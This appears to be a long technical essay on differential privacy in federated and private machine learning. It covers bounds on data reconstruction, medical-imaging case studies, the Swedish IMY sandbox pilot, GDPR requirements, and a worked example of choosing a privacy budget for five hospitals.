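An attacker who ignores the model can still succeed by luck. Let κ be the chance of success for the best such guess. If training had left Z out, the model would hold no information about it, and no attack could do better than κ. Under differential privacy with δ = 0, including Z makes any set of outputs at most e^ε times as likely, so no attack can do better than

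γ = κ · e^ε

Suppose the secret is one of a million equally likely codes, so κ is one in a million. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the attacker succeeds at most 0.3% of the time. The bound reaches 100% at an ε of about 13.8, so it guarantees no protection at or above that value.

Balle and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows all the other records is unrealistic. They chose this attacker because a defence that holds against it also holds against anyone who knows less.

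### Tighter bounds for Gaussian noise

The simple bound is loose for DP-SGD, because Gaussian noise rarely produces an output that is e^ε times as likely with the record as without it. Kaissis, Hayes and colleagues (2023) derived an exact formula in *Bounding data reconstruction attacks with the hypothesis testing interpretation of differential privacy*. If every record takes part in every step, it is

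γ = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − κ) − μ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from the standard normal distribution falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For T steps with noise multiplier σ, μ is √T/σ, which equals √(2ρ). It is the number of standard deviations of noise that separate the outputs with and without the record.

A ρ of 1.05 corresponds to ε = 8 with δ = 0.00001 and gives μ = 1.45. The table compares the two bounds at this budget for secrets of different sizes, assuming all values of the secret are equally likely.

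| What the attacker has to guess | Chance without the model | Simple bound | Bound for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of a million codes | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| A four-digit number | 0.01% | 30% | 1.2% |
| One of ten images | 10% | None | 57% |
| Yes or no | 50% | None | 93% |

The same ε gives strong protection to a long code but hardly any to a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has HIV.

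DP-SGD usually draws a random batch at each step, which makes the exact bound harder to calculate. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, estimate it by simulation. They draw many outputs from training without the target, keep the small share κ that most strongly suggests the target was present, and calculate how likely those outputs are when the target is included.

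They also built an attack to check how close the bound is to what an attacker can achieve. The attacker sees every noisy gradient, subtracts the gradients of the known records and takes the dot product of the remainder with each candidate image's gradient. The attacker then guesses the candidate with the largest total over all the steps. With ten candidate images from CIFAR-10, the attack came close to the new bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100. An earlier bound set no limit at ε = 10 and 100.

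This attacker sees what a server in federated learning sees, but also knows all the other records, which a real server rarely does. The bound protects clients from the server only if noise is added to the updates before the server can read them.

### Why ε alone does not fix the risk

Hayes and colleagues then varied the share of the data sampled at each step, adjusting the noise to keep the budget at ε = 4 over 100 steps. With ten candidates, the highest possible success rate was about 20% when each step sampled 1% of the data and about 35% when it sampled 99%. Their attack reached about 15% and 32%, respectively. Reporting only ε and δ leaves out this difference.

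Kaissis and colleagues explain why two training procedures that satisfy the same ε and δ can have different reconstruction bounds. An attacker who tests whether a record was in the data can trade false alarms against missed detections, and the noise determines the curve of possible trades. A single pair of ε and δ constrains this curve but does not determine it, and the reconstruction bound depends on the curve at a false-alarm rate of κ.

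Different kinds of noise can also give different protection at the same stated budget. In *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025) compared Gaussian noise with noise that turns the gradient in a random direction but keeps its length. At matching privacy parameters, Gaussian noise gave better accuracy and the turning noise gave better protection against the gradient inversion attack of Geiping and colleagues. The ranking of protection rests on this one attack, which Biswas and colleagues did not adapt to either kind of noise. They propose comparing defences by Bayes' capacity, the largest factor by which a noisy update can raise any attacker's chance of guessing the true gradient.

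### The threshold depends on the data's dimension

A photograph has far more possible values than a code, so revealing a photograph can take a much larger privacy budget, ρ. Balle and colleagues proved that, for some priors, reconstruction fails if ρ is much smaller than d, the number of values in the record. In September 2026, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli showed that an attack can succeed once ρ is much larger than d (*A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*).

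Their proof that reconstruction fails below the threshold starts from information. A training procedure with budget ρ reveals at most ρ nats about the target, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. If the d values are independent and Gaussian, each gets a share of ρ/d nats on average. Learning r nats about a Gaussian value can shrink the remaining squared error to no less than e^(−2r) of what it was. For any attack, therefore,

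average squared error / average squared length of the record ≥ e^(−2ρ/d)

An attacker who learns nothing and guesses the average record has a relative error of 1, and a perfect copy has an error of 0.

A small colour image has d = 3,072. At ρ = 1, the relative error is at least 0.999, so the attacker does almost no better than guessing the average. The lower bound is still 0.37 at ρ = 1,536, which corresponds to an ε of about 1,800 with δ = 0.00001. It drops to 0.14 at ρ = 3,072 and falls quickly after that.

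Real images are much more predictable than independent random numbers. If the attacker knows that the images lie in a 50-dimensional space, so that 50 numbers describe each one completely, 50 replaces 3,072 in the formula. The limit becomes 0.37 at ρ = 25, 0.14 at ρ = 50 and nearly zero at ρ = 1,536. The threshold falls from about 3,000 to about 50, which corresponds to an ε of about 100, even though the files are the same size.

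The attack above the threshold works on linear regression, a model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. At the best weights, the pulls of all the training examples and of the penalty on large weights cancel out. An attacker who knows every other example can therefore add up all the other pulls and work out the target's. Each example's pull points along its own input, so this reveals the direction of the target's input. The defence adds Gaussian noise to the final weights, which makes the attacker's calculation approximate. For sensible training settings, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that the attack's squared error, relative to the squared length of the record, is at most a constant times d/ρ.

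In the experiments, the attack began to work when ρ was about equal to d, both on synthetic data and on ImageNet photographs of elephants and pandas at several resolutions. For CIFAR-10 photographs of frogs and trucks, the attack used only the main directions in which the images vary, and its error depended on ρ divided by the number of directions. With only ten directions, the error eventually stopped falling because ten numbers cannot fully describe a photograph.

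The limit on reconstruction holds for any attack and any procedure with budget ρ, including the release of many noisy updates. The successful attack recovers one target when the attacker knows all the other data, and its proof covers only linear regression with noise added once, at the end. Nobody has shown that an attacker can reach the same threshold against a deep network trained with DP-SGD.

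The limit also applies to the error over the whole record, which can stay high while a small, sensitive part leaks. At ρ = 1.05, a model may reveal up to 1.5 bits about a scan. That is a tiny fraction of the information in the image, but a yes-or-no diagnosis needs only one bit.

### Medical images and three kinds of attacker

The strongest case for large budgets comes from medical imaging. Ziller and colleagues, whose accuracy results for small budgets appeared earlier, also estimated the risk of reconstruction at each budget. The published version of their study, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, compares three attackers:

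- The worst-case attacker already has a set of images that includes the target and only has to match it to the noisy gradient.
- The relaxed attacker does not have the target but has a perfect reconstruction method, which either returns the exact image or fails. The attacker has to decide which of the two has happened.
- The realistic attacker is a malicious server that chooses the network and the training settings. It knows the size of the images but nothing about their content.

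The table gives an upper bound on the success rate for the first two, and the measured success rate of a closed-form attack for the third. Performance is the Matthews correlation coefficient for the two classification tasks and the Dice score for outlining the liver, all in percent.

| Data | ε | Performance | Worst case | Relaxed | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, 1.3 million scans | 1 | 65.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
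| | 8 | 68.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
| | 32 | 70.0 | 13.2 | 4.0 | 0 |
| | 10¹² | 70.8 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| | No privacy | 71.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Skin lesions, 10,015 photographs | 1 | 15.6 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| | 8 | 37.5 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| | 20 | 42.8 | 22.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| | 10⁹ | 52.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| | No privacy | 51.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Liver, 131 CT scans | 1 | 42.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| | 8 | 74.7 | 18.0 | 3.7 | 0 |
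| | 20 | 79.1 | 74.2 | 27.4 | 0 |
| | 10⁹ | 91.2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| | No privacy | 91.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At ε of a billion or more, the private models performed about as well as the undefended ones, and the realistic attack failed on every image. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent.

It may seem surprising that a budget of a billion still stops an attack. A formula in *Bounding Reconstruction Attack Success of Adversaries Without Data Priors*, by Ziller, Riess and colleagues (2024), helps to explain it. Their attacker replaces the model with one whose gradient is the image itself, so without noise the reconstruction is perfect. With clipping and noise, the average correlation between the noisy result and an image of N values is at most

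1 / √(1 + Nσ²)

The noise multiplier for the skin photographs at ε = 10⁹ was 0.02. For a 224-by-224 colour image, N is 150,528 and the correlation after one step is at most 13%, because the clipped gradient's length is spread over so many pixels. An attacker with a list of candidates doesn't have this problem, since the dot product combines all the pixels into one score, which for the right candidate would be 50 standard deviations above zero. If the attacker can average 100 noisy copies of the same image, the limit on the correlation rises to 79%.

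The zeros in the table also depend on counting a reconstruction as a success only if its SSIM is above 80%. A blurred scan with an SSIM of 60% counts as a failure, even if it shows a fracture or the outline of a face. The improved attack on vision transformers described earlier averaged an SSIM of 79% with no defence, so its average reconstruction would also have counted as a failure.

The study's realistic attacker also has no prior. Meng and colleagues used a diffusion model to recover faces from gradients too noisy for a simpler search, and a malicious server could try the same with a model trained on public scans. Protection also fails in the study's own results when ε is large enough. At ε = 10¹⁵, reconstructions of 39% of the liver images came within 10% of a perfect SSIM.

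At ε = 10⁹, both theoretical bounds are 100%, so the evidence for protection is that an attack failed, as it is for defences without a formal guarantee. Ziller and colleagues acknowledge that future attacks may do better and warn against choosing arbitrarily high budgets. They recommend a very high budget only when the alternative is no privacy at all. They calculated ε per image, so the RadImageNet patients who contributed several images have a weaker guarantee than the table suggests.

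### Objections to large budgets

The main objection is that many secrets have few possible values. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car in which the attacker wants only the four digits on the licence plate, which have 10,000 possible combinations. At ρ = ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2, or an ε of about 30, the bound for Gaussian noise allows the attacker to read the plate about 70% of the time. The photograph as a whole would still be safe at that budget.

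Large privacy budgets also guarantee little protection against membership inference. A worst-case attacker can correctly tell whether a record was in the data up to 73% of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.97% of the time at ε = 8. A bound on reconstruction is therefore not enough when membership reveals a diagnosis.

Some critics fear that the name "differential privacy" will mislead people when ε is large. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) quotes a warning from the developers of differential privacy that a large ε "can also allow for a form of privacy theatre". The worry is reasonable, because a company could advertise a "mathematical guarantee" that rules out nothing because ε is so large.

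Cyffers (2025) replies in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that any method would struggle to turn privacy risk into one number, and that rejecting differential privacy for this reason pushes people towards unsafe alternatives. One example is a survey in which people sometimes give a random answer instead of the true one. If a yes-or-no answer is true 75% of the time, ε is 1.1, which looks like strong privacy. If people choose among 3,790 emoji instead and their answer is still true 75% of the time, ε is 9.3, which looks weak.

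Cyffers is right that ε can't be interpreted without knowing the number of possibilities, but the emoji example also supports the critics. In the larger survey, an attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises from 1 in 3,790 to 3 in 4.

Large budgets are easiest to justify when the alternative is a defence with no guarantee. DP-SGD with an ε in the thousands protected canaries better than the five heuristic defences that Aerni and colleagues tested. Unlike those defences, it also lets an evaluator add up the privacy budget over every use of the data. The total shows when a hospital has used up its protection against reconstruction, even if it gives no reassurance about membership inference.

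### Bounds for a particular attacker

Reconstruction robustness can also be too pessimistic, because κ is the chance that the single best guess is right. If 1% of people choose the password "123456", κ is 1%, and with ε = 4 the simple bound on an attacker's success is 55% for everyone, including someone whose password is a long random string.

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) replace κ with the chance p that the attacker's actual guess is right before seeing the model. In *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, they prove that after seeing it, with δ = 0, the chance is at most

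e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

The bound is 36% for a guess of "123456" and 0.005% for a guess with a one-in-a-million prior chance. The formula also covers attacks on many people at once. If an attacker makes one guess for each of 1,000 people, each with a prior chance of one in 10,000, at most about five guesses are right on average, compared with 0.1 without the model. For DP-SGD, where δ is not zero, the bound needs an extra term that grows with the number of targets.

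Swanberg and colleagues assume that the targets' data are independent. Two scans of the same patient, or the records of a parent and child, break this assumption, and the attacker may then learn more than the bound allows.

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) applied a similar approach to the 2020 US census in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*. The Census Bureau released its state-level data with ε = 10.6. Under a standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of inferring an attribute by more than 99 percentage points, while their worst-case bound is 52 points. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the increase below 0.001 points.

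That last figure needs care because an attacker who always answers "healthy" is already right 99.99% of the time, so the success rate can rise by at most 0.01 points. But if a guess starts with a one-in-10,000 chance of being right, such as the guess that a named person has the disease, the Gaussian formula that reproduces the 52 points lets that chance rise to about 1.1%. Although that is only one percentage point, it is a hundredfold increase.

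The attacker may also know much less than these bounds assume. In *Attaxonomy*, Cummings, Hod and colleagues (2024) sort attacks by what the attacker knows, wants and counts as success, and find that researchers have neglected many realistic combinations. They extend reconstruction robustness to an attacker who knows only how the data are distributed in the population, not any of the training records. This fits an outsider who downloads a finished model better than a hospital attacking its partners.

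A data holder can also set ε by deciding how confident an attacker may become about a sensitive fact, as Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) propose in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy*. For example, if 1% of people have a condition, the odds that a given person has it are 1 to 99. If a hospital wants to keep an attacker's belief that a patient has it at or below 10%, the odds may rise to 1 to 9, which is 11 times higher. With δ = 0, the odds can rise by a factor of at most e^ε, so ε must be no more than about 2.4.

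### What accuracy private training reaches

The accuracy at a given ε depends mostly on the amount of data, the size of the batches and the starting weights. Hayes and colleagues give a rough formula for the budget of DP-SGD:

ε ≈ q√(T · ln(1/δ)) / σ

Here q is the share of the N training examples used in each step, so a batch holds B = qN examples. The noise in each entry of the average gradient is σC/B, where C is the clipping limit. Solving the formula for σ and substituting gives

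noise per entry ≈ C√(T · ln(1/δ)) / (N · ε)

The batch size cancels out. A larger batch gives a more accurate average gradient with the same noise, and the only drawback for the client is more computing time. Small batches are worse than the formula predicts, because they would need a σ so low that the approximation fails. This is why the best private results come from batches of thousands of examples.

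The noise also shrinks as the dataset size N grows. At the same ε, δ, clipping limit and number of steps, training on RadImageNet's 1.3 million scans needs 1/130 as much noise per step as training on the 10,015 skin photographs. Training at ε = 8 lowered the score by 3 points on RadImageNet and by 14 on the skin photographs.

The table gives the accuracy of private training on two standard image tasks, where the unit of protection is one image.

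| Task | Starting weights | ε | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Random | 8 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Trained on other photographs | 8 | 86.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Random | 8 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Trained on ImageNet | 1 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Trained on ImageNet | 10 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Trained on ImageNet | 100 | 91.3 |

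Cyffers reports the 39.2%, against about 90% for the best models without privacy. The 86.7% and 81.4% come from 2022 work by De, Berrada and colleagues at DeepMind, who used very large batches. The last three rows are from Hayes and colleagues, who trained only the final layer of a network and reached 93.9% without privacy. Raising ε from 10 to 100 added only 2.2 points, so a very large privacy budget adds little accuracy when the starting weights are already good.

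Pretraining makes the largest difference, but Cyffers regards many of these results as unfair accounting. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain similar photographs, so a network trained on one has already learned much of the other. If some of the "private" images also appear in the public set, their owners have no protection, and the stated ε is wrong. Pretraining also favours models too large for people to run on their own devices, so they have to hand their data to a company, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

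For language models, Cyffers estimates that private training tends to be about five years behind ordinary training, although a private model with ε = 2 exists. Better privacy accounting can recover some of the lost accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20% less noise for the same bound on an attacker's success, which raised the accuracy of a GPT-2 model on one text classification task from 52% to 70%.

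### Client-level guarantees in deployed systems

A federation of phones usually needs a guarantee that covers everything one device contributes, and only a large federation can provide this at a modest ε. In the earlier example with 11.2 million parameters, a trusted server added noise once, and that noise was much larger than the signal from ten hospitals. With 6,500 phones in a round, the norm of the noise is about 0.5, half that of the largest possible signal.

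Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the best-documented deployment. In 2022, Google announced a Spanish next-word model trained with a device-level guarantee of ρ = 0.81. Xu, Zhang and colleagues at Google report that by 2023 the company had deployed more than twenty Gboard language models with ρ between 0.2 and 2, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 4.5 to 16 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Pretraining on public text helped keep these models accurate.

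The formula for Gaussian noise gives a better idea of what an ε of 16 protects than the usual rule of thumb, under which it is weak. At ρ = 2, an attacker guessing a four-digit PIN that someone typed succeeds at most 4% of the time, compared with 0.01% by luck. For one of a million equally likely codes, the limit is 0.3%. These limits cover all of a phone's contributions to one model, and the privacy budgets add up if the same phone helps train several models.

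The guarantee mainly protects against people who obtain the finished model. Only two of the models announced in 2023 also used secure aggregation, so for the others, phone owners had to trust Google's servers to handle the individual updates properly and add the noise.

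## What protection do clients need, and how can it be tested?

In 2022, two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a shared model to predict whether a patient with heart failure would return to hospital within 30 days. They chose federated learning so that neither would see the other's patient data. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) took the project as the first pilot of its regulatory sandbox, where it gives one project detailed legal guidance. The providers used no real patient data during the pilot.

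Each provider would train on variables such as sex, age and length of stay, then send its weights to a central server, which would combine them and return the result. IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) accepts that training on a provider's own patient data appeared lawful, but concludes that the local weights could "remember" personal data, so exchanging them might give each provider access to data about the other's patients. That would be a disclosure, which needs its own legal basis, and Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret. IMY did not assess whether an exception applied.

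IMY considered two attacks that start from the finished shared model and the attacker's own patient data. Neither was gradient inversion. In the first, membership inference, an attacker who works out that a 67-year-old woman with blood group AB was in the training data also learns that she has heart failure and, if she is not the attacker's own patient, that she is the other provider's.

In the second attack, model inversion, the attacker invents a patient record and changes its values until the model predicts a readmission risk close to 1. The attacker then assumes that the result resembles a real training record. Without a baseline, the high predicted risk is weak evidence of a resemblance, because a model that had memorised no training records would also predict a high risk for a very ill patient.

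IMY gives no success rate for either attack. The providers told it that an attacker would need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work. IMY's *English Summary* calls obtaining the data "possible, albeit cumbersome", and adds that the conclusion does not apply to other forms of federated learning.

According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, this finding led the partners not to extend the project. A Swedish government inquiry later noted that the pilot had not combined federated learning with any other protection, and that doing so might have changed the conclusion (Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen's *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026)).

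Researchers soon tested such combinations. *Can the use of privacy-enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, by Brännvall, Linge and Östman, responds to IMY's findings by testing differential privacy and homomorphic encryption on textbook models. Encryption alone would not stop IMY's attacks, because the hospitals would still decrypt the shared model. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (2025) reports that adding secure aggregation to differential privacy significantly improved the trade-off between privacy and utility. AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI, supported the pilot and followed it with LeakPro, a project whose public code now includes the attacks by Valadi and colleagues.

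IMY has since become more encouraging. Its report *Integritet och ny teknik 2020–2024* (2025) recommends more state funding for privacy-enhancing technology and lists as advantages of federated analysis that the parties do not have to share their data or collect it in one place. It also warns that no technique protects completely. The report mentions the 2023 pilot but does not revise its finding. In March 2026 IMY published another sandbox report, *Trusted execution environments for connected vehicles*, on processing data in sealed hardware.

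### What the law and the standards require

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identifiable person. Under its recital 26, a person is identifiable if someone could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used", taking into account the cost, time and available technology. If identifying someone would take a specialist a couple of weeks, the GDPR might or might not cover the information.

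The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this idea to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must be able to show that the likelihood of extracting personal data from it is insignificant, and should consider testing it against attacks. The law site datenrecht.ch reports that IMY referred to the opinion in a later sandbox case.

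Neither text says how small "insignificant" is. The Swedish inquiry found in June 2026 that no general guidelines existed for testing resistance to re-identification. It proposes that one agency give guidance on assessing the risk of re-identification and that another explore differential privacy in healthcare, where it sees a need for guidance on acceptable privacy loss.

The inquiry describes a practical method, the motivated-intruder test, which the UK's data protection regulator recommends. A competent person without specialist skills tries to identify people in the data using public sources such as the internet and libraries, without breaking in anywhere or committing other crimes. If the attempt fails, the protection is considered sufficient. The Swedish pilot might have passed this test, since the providers thought an attack would require a specialist. IMY still treated the exchange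 as a disclosure, so the outcome can depend on which attacker a regulator assumes.

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy guarantees. They cover the size of ε, the unit of protection and which parties people have to trust with their raw data.

None of these documents requires a particular SSIM or other image-similarity score. The legal question is whether someone could learn something about a person, and with how much effort. We can't answer that from an SSIM of 0.3, and the Swedish model had no images to compare. Even in an image, the part that identifies someone may be small. Ziller and colleagues point out that an attacker can work out the contours of a patient's face from an MRI scan without a name on it and match them to public photographs.

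### Different clients, different secrets

Patients may want to hide the contents of a record, a single diagnosis, or the fact that a clinic treated them. Ziller and colleagues assume, without survey evidence, that patients probably worry more about reconstruction than about membership inference. This assumption is least convincing when the dataset covers one disease, as in the Swedish pilot.

A phone user's sensitive data is the text they typed, such as a password or a message to a doctor. That text may be spread over thousands of examples, so protecting individual examples is not enough.

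Hospitals and banks have to protect their patients and customers, but they also have secrets of their own. A hospital may not want its partners to know its death rate, and a bank may not want competitors to know its share of bad loans. Wine growers in Spain and Italy have the same concern in TITAN, an EU research project that the inquiry describes. They want a shared model for decisions on irrigation and pests, but for competitive reasons they do not want to share their growing methods or financial figures.

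The design of the training also affects who can learn these secrets. The inquiry describes a 2022 sandbox at Norway's data protection authority, in which banks explored training a model against money laundering. The model would go from one bank to the next instead of to a server that averages updates. The authority judged the risk of anyone recreating personal data from the model to be low, but hard to assess because the technique was new. With only two banks, each could subtract the model it passed on from the one it got back, which would give the other bank's exact update. Secure aggregation can't prevent this because the banks never add their updates together.

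There is little direct evidence of what participants expect. In the inquiry's survey and workshops, Swedish public bodies said the rules for established ways of removing identities were usually clear, but they did not know when they had done enough. For encryption, they were unsure which requirements applied and worried that someone might break it later. These are the views of organisations that hold data, not of patients or phone users.

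The table matches each need to a test, a score and a defence.

| Who | Secret | Test | Score | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | The whole record, such as a scan | Reconstruct the most exposed records, using a strong prior | Share of people a judge recognises, minus the share recognised without the update | Secure aggregation and patient-level DP, perhaps with a fairly large ε |
| Patient | One fact, such as a diagnosis | Try every possible value and see which fits the update best | Gain over the best guess from other information | Patient-level DP with a small ε |
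| Patient | Being in the data | Membership inference on canaries | True-positive rate at a low false-positive rate | Patient-level DP with a small ε |
| Phone user | Anything typed on the phone | Plant rare phrases on test phones and try to recover them | Share recovered exactly, compared with chance | Client-level DP, with secure aggregation or sealed hardware |
| Hospital | Totals, such as a death rate | Property inference by a partner | Error, compared with an estimate from published figures | Secure aggregation; client-level DP in a large federation |
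| Bank | Its customers, and its share of bad loans | Source and property inference by another bank | Gain over a guess based on market share | Secure aggregation, with contracts if there are few banks |

The defences in the last two rows are the weakest. With ten hospitals, the noise needed for client-level privacy would obscure the signal from a large model, as calculated earlier. A small federation of organisations may have to accept that partners learn some totals, or use contracts to forbid partners from looking at them.

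### An example: five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals, each with 2,000 heart failure patients, want to train the Swedish readmission model. Cummings and colleagues describe an attack through three roles, which the hospitals can use as a checklist. The crafter chooses the data and the target, the attacker has certain knowledge and a goal, and the evaluator chooses the score and a baseline. The researchers applied this scheme to birth records that Israel's Ministry of Health released in 2024.

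The most important attacker here is an employee of one of the hospitals, who sees the shared model after every round and has records of similar patients. An outsider sees only the finished model, and the hospitals use secure aggregation to hide their individual updates from the server.

The target is a named woman, and the secret is whether she is in the data, which would mean she has heart failure. If one in 20 women of her age in the region is in the data, the baseline guess is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The unit of protection is the patient, so each hospital combines all of a patient's admissions before clipping her contribution.

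The law sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so the hospitals have to choose one and defend it. Suppose they decide that nobody's belief about her should rise above 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The odds may then grow by a factor of at most 4.75, which gives ε = ln 4.75 ≈ 1.56, with a small δ to allow for rare exceptions.

The hospitals plan 50 rounds, and in each round every hospital computes one gradient over all its patients. With δ = 0.00001, the formulas given earlier require a noise multiplier of about 22.5. Each hospital knows its own share of the noise and can subtract it, so the other four shares must supply all the required variance. Each hospital therefore adds a quarter of that variance.

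If the model has 1,000 weights, the noise in the average gradient has a norm of about 0.08 times the clipping limit C, while the signal can be at most C. A strict guarantee may therefore reduce this small model's accuracy only slightly. For the 11.2-million-parameter image model, the noise would be about 8.4 times C. The noise also grows as the number of patients falls, and with 1,000 patients in total, it would rise to 0.8 times C for the small model. Ziller and colleagues note that most medical AI algorithms approved by US regulators had trained on fewer than 1,000 samples.

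**The worst-case test.** At this noise level, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of people outside the data can correctly flag at most 2.2% of patients in it. If the attacker flagged the woman, the belief about her would rise from 5% to about 10%, still below the limit. If she had been treated at two of the hospitals, her data would count twice. The attacker could then correctly flag up to 4.5% of such patients, and the belief would rise to about 19%.

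The hospitals can check these limits with canaries, here invented patients with unusual values. If they use as many models and canaries as Aerni and colleagues did, the attack makes about 16,000 guesses about canaries in the data and 16,000 about canaries left out. If it flags 160 of the absent canaries, it should flag no more than about 350 of those present. If it flags 800 of them, the software probably has an error, such as a missing clipping step. A count below 350 would not justify reducing the noise.

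**The hospitals' own secrets.** Patient-level noise does not hide a hospital's readmission rate. With secure aggregation, a hospital can subtract its own update from the sum and estimate the average rate of the other four. It can't work out their individual rates as long as all five take part in every round. If one drops out, the others can roughly estimate its rate by comparing the sums with and without it. The hospitals could agree to cancel any round with a missing member, or decide that the rate isn't secret if a public register already lists it.

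The model gives each patient a risk between 0 and 1, so staff need the risks to be well calibrated and the patients most at risk to rank highest. The hospitals could measure utility by fixing recall at 60% and comparing the defended model's number of false alarms with that of the best undefended federated model.

Small test sets make it harder to judge how much a defence reduces recall. If a hospital tests on 400 patients and 20% are readmitted within 30 days, it has 80 readmissions, and a measured recall of 60% is uncertain by about 11 percentage points in either direction. One hospital can't detect a small loss from the defence with that much uncertainty. The five hospitals should repeat the training with different splits and pool their results.

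### When worst-case tests block useful projects

Ziller and colleagues object that the worst-case attacker already has the record it is looking for, so it would have little reason to attack. They argue that defending against it reduces accuracy that patients need. Valadi and colleagues make a similar point about the Swedish pilot, which ended despite its potential to improve care. The inquiry warns that uncertainty about testing leads organisations to protect data more than necessary or not to share it at all. It estimates that better data sharing in Swedish public administration could be worth 30 to 80 billion kronor a year, of which 10 to 40 billion depends directly on privacy-enhancing technology.

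The objection is strongest when the secret is a whole scan and membership in the training data reveals little. It is weaker for the five hospitals, because an attacker needs only a few facts about the woman to learn her diagnosis. She may have been treated at the attacker's hospital for something else, in which case it would have her age, sex and blood group. The small readmission model also suggests that worst-case protection can come with an acceptable loss of accuracy. It would make sense to calculate the noise required and measure that loss before abandoning either the project or the guarantee.

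### When realistic tests go out of date

Passing a realistic test shows only that current attacks fail. Gradient pruning looked safe until CI-Net inverted pruned gradients, and a partner who has stored the shared model from every round can try each new attack on the stored copies. A heart failure diagnosis is still sensitive 20 years after training. Recital 26 of the GDPR refers to technological developments as well as current technology, so a test result from 2026 may not settle the legal question for long. The result of a motivated-intruder test also goes out of date, because better attack software lets people without specialist skills do more.

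The hospitals can repeat the realistic tests every year, but they can't recall a model that a partner has already copied. They could limit this risk by deleting stored updates and earlier versions of the model, but this protects them only from partners who delete their copies.

Cryptography can also weaken over time, as the Swedish public bodies feared. IMY advises organisations to keep encrypted personal data secure because someone might break the encryption. If the cryptography behind secure aggregation were broken, a server that had stored the masked updates could remove the masks and see each hospital's individual update. In the five-hospital example, each update would still contain that hospital's noise, but with only half the planned standard deviation, so the attacker's limit would rise from 2.2% to 4.5% of patients at the same false-positive rate.
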